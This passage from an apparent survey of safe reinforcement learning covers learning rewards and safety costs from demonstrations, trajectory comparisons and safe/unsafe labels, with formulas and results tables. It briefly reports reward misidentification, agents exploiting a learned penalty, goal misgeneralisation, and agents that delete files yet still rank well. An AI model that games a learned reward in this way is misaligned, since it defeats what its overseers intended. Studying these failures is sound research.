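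$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log \phi(s).$$

In a familiar state, the robot receives nearly the full task reward. In a state with $\phi = 0.1$, a task reward of 1 becomes a loss of about 2, so the robot does better by returning to familiar states. SafeQIL also limits the estimated value of an unfamiliar state, using the value of a similar state from the demonstrations. This keeps the robot from seeking out states that appear to offer a large reward only because nobody has visited them.

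The researchers recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard and gave each learner 40 of these runs per task. The human runs incurred no safety cost. The table gives the average cost and reward per run. For comparison, it includes an ordinary reinforcement learner that ignored safety.

| Task | People: cost, reward | Ordinary learner: cost, reward | VICRL: cost, reward | SafeQIL: cost, reward |
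|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 0, 11.4 | 49.2, 27.5 | 63.0, 21.9 | 34.2, 5.3 |
| Circle within a boundary | 0, 24.3 | 392.2, 58.8 | 5.5, 26.3 | 29.3, 27.1 |
| Press buttons with a car | 0, 14.1 | 299.3, 19.5 | 34.7, −14.1 | 70.1, −3.8 |
| Push an object with a car | 0, 7.5 | 245.4, 1.5 | 55.8, −9.1 | 57.2, −0.6 |

SafeQIL was safer than the ordinary learner in every task, but it came close to the human demonstrators only in the circling task. There, VICRL was even safer and earned almost the same reward. SafeQIL did not earn a positive reward in either car task. The results come from three training runs per method, and in the button task the variation in SafeQIL's cost was larger than its average cost. Removing the limit on the value of unfamiliar states made the cost in the first task vary more but did not raise its average.

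These results are a reason for caution about constraint learning in general. With 40 human demonstrations, VICRL and one of the two versions of Malik and colleagues' method were less safe in the first task than a learner that had no information about safety. In most of the successes reported above, the experts were programs whose behaviour fitted the learner's assumptions.

SafeQIL does not identify a constraint, so it does not need to assume that every detour has a reason. However, it requires an observable reward and further practice in the environment, during which the robot can still do harm. It also produces no separate constraint that a designer could inspect or add to a new task.

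### Constraints for language-model agents

For an agent that reads and writes text, a constraint might be a sentence such as "do not reveal private data". In earlier work, people wrote these sentences and a language model turned them into costs. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning the constraints from examples of text. Their framework infers the reward together with several costs, rather than assuming the reward is known. It needs demonstrations of good behaviour and of bad behaviour, such as a reply that insults the user or a move in a text game that kills the player. The bad examples remove much of the guesswork about what the expert avoided, and make the method similar to learning costs from labelled runs.

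The method learns a number for each state and action, which estimates how likely the action is to break a rule. It doesn't produce sentences, despite the title. Chua and colleagues tested it on a 5-by-5 grid where the agent reads its position as text ("You are in room (x, y)") and has to avoid a dangerous room. They supplied the reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the framework can infer it. Partway through, they added a second dangerous room and gave the learner new demonstrations that reflected it.

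A version that stored its estimates in a table broke the rule 0.83 times per run before the change and 1.52 times after it. Without a constraint, the agent broke the rule 1.76 times per run before the change and 2.59 times after it. The agent reached the goal safely in only about a fifth of runs either way.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with the learned constraint. It broke no rules before or after the change, but its average success rate was 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points over ten trials. Those figures are consistent with two trials that always succeeded and eight that never did. An agent can also break no rules by never getting near the dangerous room. With a handwritten constraint, the same model succeeded 90% of the time and broke the rule less than once in ten runs.

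## Learning behaviour from comparisons of trajectories

Learning from comparisons requires a person only to judge the agent's behaviour, whereas learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task. For example, almost anyone can watch a one-legged robot attempt two backflips and pick the better one, even though nobody can show it how to do a backflip. As the agent acts, a person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the learner uses these choices to infer a reward for the agent to maximise.

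### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, set out the version that most later work builds on. A neural network $\hat r(s,a)$ estimates the reward of each step, and three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, from the agent's runs. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
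3. The learner fits $\hat r$ to all the answers so far.

The fitting uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the summed predicted reward of a clip as its score:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The learner changes the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the answers people chose:

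$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \ln \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-).$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is the clip the person chose and $\sigma^-$ is the other one. A tie counts as half a preference for each clip. The learner discards pairs that the person can't compare.

Suppose the owner of the vase sees two clips, each three steps long. In one, the robot starts on its way round the vase. In the other, it goes straight ahead and breaks the vase on the last step. The network gives the detour a total reward of $-3$ and the clip with the breakage $-2.5$, so it predicts that she will pick the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 38%. She picks the detour, so the loss is $-\ln 0.38 = 0.97$. Training then lowers the total predicted reward of the clip with the breakage. Once it reaches $-4.5$, the predicted probability that she picks the detour is 82% and the loss is 0.20.

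People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that any given answer is random. They also average the outputs of several networks, each trained on a different sample of the answers.

People have to keep comparing clips during training, because an improving policy reaches states that the early clips didn't contain. In the video game Pong, a reward fitted only to early clips sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the agent kept up endless rallies.

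### What the first experiments achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared clips of 1 to 2 seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated human, they performed slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

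The Atari results, from 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent beat an agent that the same algorithm had trained on the game's real score. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The backflip had no reward function to compare against. The researchers answered 900 queries in less than an hour, and the one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. This was the best evidence that comparisons can teach a behaviour nobody knows how to write down. The robot results with human feedback are weaker than they look, because they come from one training run per task, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the eight robots.

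Comparisons can't teach an agent much about behaviour it never tries. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard to explore, an agent trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore had the agent imitate demonstrations before it began learning from comparisons. Across nine games, mostly with a simulated human, the demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Comparisons let the agent surpass its demonstrator in two games. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone, unless the learner also labelled the demonstrations as better than clips of the agent's early play.

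### Credit within a clip

The owner's answer doesn't show which step broke the vase. The network can lower the reward of that step by 2, or lower the reward of all three steps by two-thirds each. Either way the total is $-4.5$ and the loss is 0.20. But the robot plans with the rewards of single steps. If the network lowers all three, the robot avoids two harmless cells, and the penalty for breaking a vase is only two-thirds, so the robot would break one to save a single step.

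*PAWS* (2026) describes this as a basic ambiguity in comparing segments. Other comparisons can reduce it, for example if the owner approves of a clip in which the robot crosses the first two cells and then turns away. But a standard method may still fail to find the decisive step. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plotted learned rewards for a task in which a robot closes a box, and found them almost flat within each clip. It attributes this to the Bradley–Terry model, which only requires the preferred clip to score slightly higher overall.

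Shorter clips would leave fewer steps that could explain the person's choice, but they also give the person less to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that the agent learned far less from each question comparing single frames than from each question comparing clips.

Most remedies use information from other sources. The search-based method gives more weight to steps that resemble expert demonstrations. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) train a model to predict what happens next and assume that the states most important for this prediction also mattered most to the person. They then divide the clip's predicted reward among its states in proportion to their importance. This improved learning in walking and object-handling tasks. The assumption seems less suited to side effects, because a broken vase may hardly change where the robot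 goes next. PAWS estimates how good each segment is as a whole, rather than assigning rewards to single steps, and trains the policy on that estimate. It also limits how much each update can change the policy.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly, yet an agent trained on it can still learn the wrong behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call this reward misidentification. For each of three simulated robots, they trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons labelled by a program that used the true reward.

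| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward gave its own failing policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In most of the training runs for the feeding task, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Its reward therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head.

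The accuracy figures did not reveal the errors in the reward because the test comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the training data. Only maximising the reward drives an agent towards the states where the reward is wrong.

Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, which was misled by the position of the spoon, an input that does affect the true reward. In a separate feeding test, hiding information about the food cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping food on it. An agent trained on the true reward without that information still succeeded 99% of the time. The reward model therefore needs information about whatever the person was judging, even if the policy can do the task without it.

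Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, but this made the problem worse because the agent exploited the penalty too. Their fifty rounds of new comparisons on the agent's latest behaviour didn't solve the problem either, although continuing to ask for comparisons had fixed the endless rallies in Pong.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates reward misidentification to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always on the right during training, and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Those agents had trained on a correct reward, whereas in misidentification the reward is wrong.

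A person who explains their choice can rule out some of the wrong reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, add a short sentence to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$, and a trained network turns the clip into a vector $\phi$. The method splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

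$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes the contribution of $\phi_\parallel$ to the reward predict the person's choice. The stricter version also makes the contribution of $\phi_\perp$ equal for both clips, so that nothing unrelated to the reason can explain the choice.

In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. After the researchers swapped the colours, a reward learned from comparisons alone predicted 54% of the choices correctly. Training it together with a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60%, and adding reasons for the comparisons raised it to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a program supplied the same correct reason every time. People would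 give vaguer and sometimes wrong reasons, and Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with them.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The formula so far assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. One of their examples compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet lost any reward. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip therefore has the higher total reward, even though the car is about to crash.

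They replace summed reward with regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip of $k$ steps is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k)\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The person is then more likely to choose the clip with the lower regret, by the same Bradley–Terry formula.

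Suppose the two robots from the earlier example, one heading for its goal and the other walking in a circle, both start 6 steps from the goal, a door. Each takes 4 steps, which bring the second robot back to where it began. Both earn $-4$, but the regret of the direct walk is $-6 - (-4 - 2) = 0$, and the regret of the circle is $-6 - (-4 - 6) = 4$. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the direct walk.

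Regret also resolves an ambiguity that summed reward can't. If the network adds 2 to the reward of every step, two clips of equal length gain the same amount and the predicted choices don't change. But if this raises the robot's reward per step from $-1$ to $+1$, the robot does best by never reaching the door. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best policies, whereas answers based on summed reward may not.

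Fifty volunteers learned the rewards of a delivery game and then gave 1,812 preferences. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person gave, so the regret model predicted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. When the learner had few answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but both led to one when the learner had many.

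Methods that assume summed reward have worked even though people may judge by regret. If people do judge by regret, a network trained with these methods learns something close to the advantage of each action, meaning how much worse the action is than the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the effects of this mistake. It may do little harm, because an agent that maximises the exact advantage as if it were reward ends up with the right policy.

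Another way to close the gap is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to judge by either regret or summed reward. With ten people per group, both kinds of training brought answers closer to the intended model. When people then moved to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group. Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not shift them significantly towards regret. People's answers were already closer to regret, which left less room for improvement.

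### Learning the policy without a reward

Regret is awkward to compute, because $V^*$ changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the reward. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid both the reward and $V^*$. They use a form of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. If $\alpha$ is the weight of that bonus, the advantage of an action under the best policy is

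$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the learner can score clips with the policy alone:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Suppose each clip has two steps, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. If the policy gives each action in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5 and each action in the other clip 0.25, the clips score $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625)$, or 80%. Training changes the policy directly to raise this probability. When there are few comparisons, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions nobody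 has compared. The method therefore gives the rejected clips less weight, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded actions.

In six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a simulated human who judged by regret, the method beat one that learned a reward first in most tests where the robot received exact positions. With camera images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the reward-learning method, and used about a fifth of the parameters. Results were less consistent when real people made the comparisons. On a standard scale, the method scored 109 for a hopping robot with 100 comparisons, against 89 for the reward-learning method, but 48 against 72 for a walking robot with 500 comparisons. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who compared the walking robot's trajectories followed preset rules that didn't match the regret model.

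Skipping the reward leaves the robot with only a policy, as in imitation learning, so it can't make a new plan when the door moves. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same method for agents that must also be safe, which usually requires a separate measure of cost.

### Language-model agents

When both clips are a single step from the same starting state, the formula above reduces to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains language models on pairs of replies. At the time, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset comparing multi-step runs of language models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were generating such comparisons automatically for agents that use tools such as search engines and code.

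Training usually starts with imitation. The agent in *MATRIX* (2025) first learned to imitate 177,000 verified runs. It then learned from 11,000 pairs of alternative next steps, sampled during a run and checked to see which was better. *TriPhysBench* (2026) instead compares whole runs of an agent that answers questions about videos, and ranks a run with the right final answer above one with a wrong answer or none. A program can easily apply this rule, but the rule covers only what someone thought to check. If an agent deletes a file on its way to the right answer, its run still ranks above one with a wrong answer.

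Choosing whether to compare steps or whole runs raises the credit problem again. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes the trade-off for DPO. Comparing whole runs gives a stable signal but makes it hard to tell which action deserved the credit. Comparing steps is more precise, but it is noisy when the learner can make only a few trial runs from each step, and it can miss behaviour that helps only after several actions. The paper's method adds comparisons between groups of actions that together complete a sub-task.

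*Davinci-Tool* (2026) isolates the effect of a single decision. It saves the state of the environment partway through a run, tries several actions from there, and lets the same policy finish each branch. If one branch succeeds and another fails, the difference comes from the action and what followed from it. In the vase room, this would mean returning the robot to the cell before the vase, then sending it left in one branch and forward in the other. The approach needs a restorable environment, so it suits simulated tools better than real ones, where an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

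Where no such reset is possible, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) pairs similar states from a better and a worse run and compares them. It ranks runs mainly by whether the final answer is correct, then favours fewer tool calls and steps. This makes agents quicker, but it could also discourage them from making an extra call to check that an action is safe.

Some comparisons come from another language model. For tool choices that are rare in recorded runs, *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) prompts a model to predict how the run would continue after each of two tools and to judge whether each would complete the task. It uses the result only if at least three such comparisons are valid. This filter removes unstable judgements, but the model still judges only task completion. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides pairs of complete tool-use runs for the same request, which can be used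 to test such judges. Several models produced the runs under varied instructions, so the failures are mistakes that agents actually make.

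## Learning safety costs from trajectory labels and comparisons

When the owner of the vase prefers a slow, careful run to a quick one that breaks the vase, her answer combines judgements about speed and damage. A reward learned from such answers combines them too, so it fixes how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid breaking the vase. Several methods instead collect human feedback on safety alone. They learn a cost from this feedback, leave the task reward unchanged, and train the agent to earn reward while keeping the cost below a limit.

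### Asking two questions instead of one

Using both labels and comparisons to learn safety costs comes from work on language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's overall preferences between replies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it as safe or unsafe. They then ranked replies to the same prompt once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan may rank highest for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness.

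The helpfulness rankings train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C$, by lowering

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_1\, C(y_1)\big) - \ln\sigma\big(s_2\, C(y_2)\big).$$

As before, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. Here $y_1$ is the more harmful reply of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe reply and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful reply the higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Rankings alone could order the replies by harm, but they would not separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Training then raises the average reward of the model's replies while holding their average cost below a limit, and puts more weight on the cost whenever that average exceeds the limit.

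Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). Dai and colleagues tried combining reward and cost with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the replies more helpful. The later rounds added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model, so asking about helpfulness and safety separately explains only part of the improvement.

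The limit applies to the average cost, and safe replies have negative costs. Nine safe replies at $-3$ and one harmful reply at $+20$ average $-0.7$, so a model can stay below a limit of zero and still give some very harmful replies.

### One label for many steps

In Safe RLHF, each label applies to a single reply. A robot may act for 1,000 steps before anyone judges it, and an "unsafe" label doesn't show which step was unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, address this problem with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They assume that the task reward is easy to specify, such as the time a car takes to reach its destination. The cost is harder to specify because it would have to cover every aggressive lane change and risky overtake, and passengers disagree about what counts as risky.

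In RLSF, each step has a cost of either 0 or 1. An evaluator watches a run, then labels each segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The natural model computes the probability that a segment is safe by multiplying together its steps' probabilities of being safe. Over long segments, this product shrinks almost to zero even when every step is probably safe, which makes training unstable.

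Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate approaches

$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

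Suppose the robot crosses the vase room ten times and breaks the vase in six of those runs, and the owner labels each whole run as safe or unsafe. The step that breaks the vase occurs only in unsafe runs, so it correctly gets a cost of 1. Steps on the detour occur only in safe runs and get 0. But every run begins in the same cell, and if the robot's first step is also always the same, that step occurs in six unsafe runs and four safe ones. Its estimated probability of being safe is 0.4, so the learner wrongly assigns it a cost. If the robot then breaks the vase in only three of its next ten runs, the totals become nine unsafe and eleven safe, and the learner no longer assigns that cost.

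All such errors make the robot too cautious. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, and a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. This guarantee assumes that the data cover every state and that the evaluator notices every unsafe step. If the evaluator misses one and labels its segment safe, the learned cost can be too low and the robot not cautious enough.

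Shorter segments reduce the false charges but need more labels. In tests with simulated traffic, an untrained driver was so unsafe that an evaluator would have labelled nearly every long segment unsafe. In the Goal and Push families of robot tasks, the robot touched small obstacles so briefly that a label for a long segment gave little information about them. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step in all of these tests. For one Goal task, that meant about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million labels. A program generated the labels from the true cost.

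To reduce queries, RLSF shows the evaluator only novel runs. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states tend to share a code, and records the codes that appear in labelled runs. A run counts as novel if enough of its states have new codes. The agent visits fewer new states as its policy settles, so queries become rarer without a preset schedule. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 queries and led to better results than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, each with a budget of 2,000. However, RLSF does not query runs through familiar states, even if the classifier is wrong about those states.

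Whole-run labels worked well in some tasks. In Point Circle, where a simple robot has to circle without crossing two boundaries, RLSF needed about 890 labels. It earned a reward of 36.4 and broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps. The best run of a learner that knew the true cost earned 45.3 and broke the constraint on 0.4% of steps. With labels for every step, RLSF earned 24.7 in Point Goal, close to the 26.2 earned by the learner that knew the true cost, and kept its cost below the limit.

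The learned cost also helped train another robot, which is one of the main reasons for keeping it separate. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from the Point robot, using only information about its surroundings. They then used it to train Doggo, which is harder to control, without collecting more feedback. In the Goal task, Doggo had an average cost of 37.3, under the limit of 40. A Doggo trained on the true cost earned slightly more reward and had an average cost of 40.9.

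### Dividing the blame along a run

RLSF requires the limit in advance. In the example of the car that swerves around a pothole, neither the cost nor the limit is known, and a person can only say whether the drive was acceptable. Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for this situation. At certain points in a run, the evaluator says whether it is still acceptable. If it is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, something in steps 21 to 40 made it unacceptable. The method assumes that nothing the agent does later can make a rejected run acceptable again.

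A neural network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a short summary of what has happened so far. For each step it produces a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable after step } t) = p_0 \times p_1 \times \cdots \times p_t.$$

Each factor is therefore the proportion of the previous probability that remains after the step. A factor near 1 means that the step gave no new reason to reject the run, and a low factor means that it probably did. Since no factor exceeds 1, the probability can never increase, as the assumption requires. Training adjusts the network so that these products match the evaluator's labels.

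Suppose the four steps of a run have the factors 0.99, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.97. The probability that the run is acceptable is 0.97 after two steps, 0.49 after the third and 0.47 after the fourth, so the third step accounts for almost all of the drop.

Algorithms for constrained MDPs need costs that add up, whereas these factors multiply. TraCeS therefore takes logarithms and defines the cost of a step as

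$$\tilde c_t = -\ln p_t.$$

The four steps have costs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.69 and 0.03, which add up to 0.75, or $-\ln 0.47$. The user chooses the share $d$ of runs that should be acceptable, and the limit on the average total cost is $-\ln d$. Low and colleagues use $d = 0.9$, which gives a limit of 0.105. The example run's total cost is about seven times this limit, but a policy could still produce such a run about one time in seven if its other runs had zero cost.

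Replacing products with sums changes the requirement, but only in the safe direction. Let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability that a whole run is acceptable. The user wants its average to be at least $d$. The algorithm instead limits the average of $-\ln \hat p$, and Jensen's inequality connects the two:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[\hat p] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\ln \hat p] \;\ge\; \ln d.$$

The algorithm enforces the second inequality as its cost limit. The first inequality always holds, because the logarithm falls steeply for small probabilities, so one bad run lowers the average logarithm more than several good runs can make up for. Any policy within the cost limit therefore meets the user's requirement, but a policy can meet the requirement and still exceed the limit. For example, if nine runs in ten have $\hat p = 0.99$ and the tenth has $\hat p = 0.2$, the average probability is 0.91, which meets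 the requirement, but the average cost is 0.17, so the algorithm rejects the policy.

The requirement becomes stricter as the network becomes more confident. A run with $\hat p = 0.001$ costs 6.9, so a policy may produce such runs at most 1.5% of the time, although $d = 0.9$ appears to allow 10%. However, the inequality depends only on the network's predictions, so it offers no protection if the network gives a probability of 0.99 to a run that a person would reject.

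Low and colleagues don't claim to recover the true cost. In their tests, the hidden cost was 1 for each step in violation, and a run became unacceptable once the total passed 25. The learned cost tended to peak near the moment of crossing, so the same action could have a learned cost near zero early in a run and a high one later. The policy therefore receives the network's summary of the run as an extra input. The learned cost may also transfer less well than RLSF's, since it depends on the history of the run and on the limit behind the labels.

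The table shows three of the twelve tasks. CarCircle1 and PointCircle1 are circling tasks with boundaries, and Hopper is a one-legged robot with a speed limit. Each entry gives the reward, the average cost and, for the methods that learn from labels, the number of labelled runs. The average cost should not exceed 25. The simple baseline learns a cost for each step and a separate limit.

| Task | True cost known | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS |
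|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 14.3; 33.8; 7,479 | 18.0; 28.2; 12,000 | 17.4; 11.3; 4,005 |
| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,578; 20.4; 6,690 | 1,620; 284.2; 6,000 | 1,611; 17.1; 2,993 |
| PointCircle1 | 46.6; 21.5 | 41.9; 1.6; 3,244 | 40.2; 25.3; 12,000 | 43.2; 16.2; 5,830 |

In the first two tasks, TraCeS stayed within the limit with far fewer labelled runs than RLSF, even though RLSF was given the limit. RLSF's difficulty may come from an ambiguity, since adding the same amount to a run's total cost and to the limit leaves its predictions unchanged. In PointCircle1, TraCeS used many more labelled runs than RLSF. When capped at 3,000 labelled runs, it still met the limit, with an average cost of 15.5, and its reward fell only to 40.6.

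In these tasks, however, the program that simulated the evaluator gave a label every 20 steps, which adds up to 50 labels for a full run of the hopper. A person could provide the same information by marking the first checkpoint at which the run had become unacceptable, but would have to watch closely. Low and colleagues also tried giving a single label at the end of each of 5,000 runs. The average cost then stayed within the limit in two of four tasks, just exceeded it in a third, and was twice the limit in the fourth, the half-cheetah.

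Wrong labels affected some tasks more than others. With 1,000 labelled runs and one label in ten reversed, the average cost stayed within the limit on three of four tasks. On the hopper task, it reached 34, above the limit, with only one label in twenty reversed. The average costs here and in the table don't show what share of runs was acceptable, which is what the user specifies through $d$.

### Comparisons show the order but hardly the size

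People may find it easier to say which of two runs was safer than to say when a run became unacceptable. But comparisons provide little information about the size of the costs, which is needed to check a limit on average cost. Suppose a policy produces nine runs with a true cost of 10 and one with a true cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25. A model that assigns the last run a cost of 40 still ranks it as the least safe, but the estimated average is 13, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

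The Bradley–Terry formula does little to correct this, because with a difference of 30 between two runs it already predicts the person's choice with almost complete certainty. Raising the difference to 190 barely changes the prediction, so training puts almost no pressure on the difference to grow. Labelling each run as safe or unsafe doesn't help either, because 40 is already on the correct side of 25.

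In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that this error is common because accidents lead to more accidents. A robot that has hit one obstacle is often close to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs. They find that a plain Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution of costs and therefore underestimates the average cost.

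Their method, PbCRL, uses comparisons together with a safe or unsafe label for each run, and sets the limit on the learned cost to zero, much as Safe RLHF does. The difference is in how it treats an unsafe run with learned cost $\hat C$. The usual loss is $-\ln\sigma(\hat C)$, which becomes small once $\hat C$ is clearly positive. PbCRL replaces it with

$$-\ln\sigma(\hat C - \delta), \qquad \delta > 0.$$

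The dead zone is the interval from 0 to $\delta$. An unsafe run's learned cost already has the right sign there, but the loss keeps pushing it upwards. At $\hat C = 0.5$, the push has strength 0.38 under the usual loss and 0.62 with $\delta = 1$. Li and colleagues prove that every unsafe run gets a higher learned cost than it would without the dead zone, so high costs become more common. The proof assumes that training can adjust each run's cost independently, but in practice one network produces them all.

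The dead zone adds a safety margin by raising the learned cost of every unsafe run by the same rule, whether the run's true cost was 40 or 200. Because it doesn't measure how harmful a run was, the right margin has to be found by trial or from further labels. In the Goal task, which had a cost limit of 20, the average true cost was 28.1 with $\delta = 0$, 18.5 with $\delta = 1$ and 16.5 with $\delta = 2$, and the reward fell as $\delta$ rose. PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ during policy training to bring the share of runs that the model classifies as unsafe closer to the share that the evaluator labels unsafe.

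PbCRL also adds a term that favours a wide spread of learned costs, because a policy learns little when all its runs are assigned similar costs. Removing this term lowered the reward in Goal from 23.4 to 20.7.

The table gives the reward and average true cost in Goal and in Button, a harder task with moving obstacles.

| Task (limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
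| Goal (20) | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Button (40) | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

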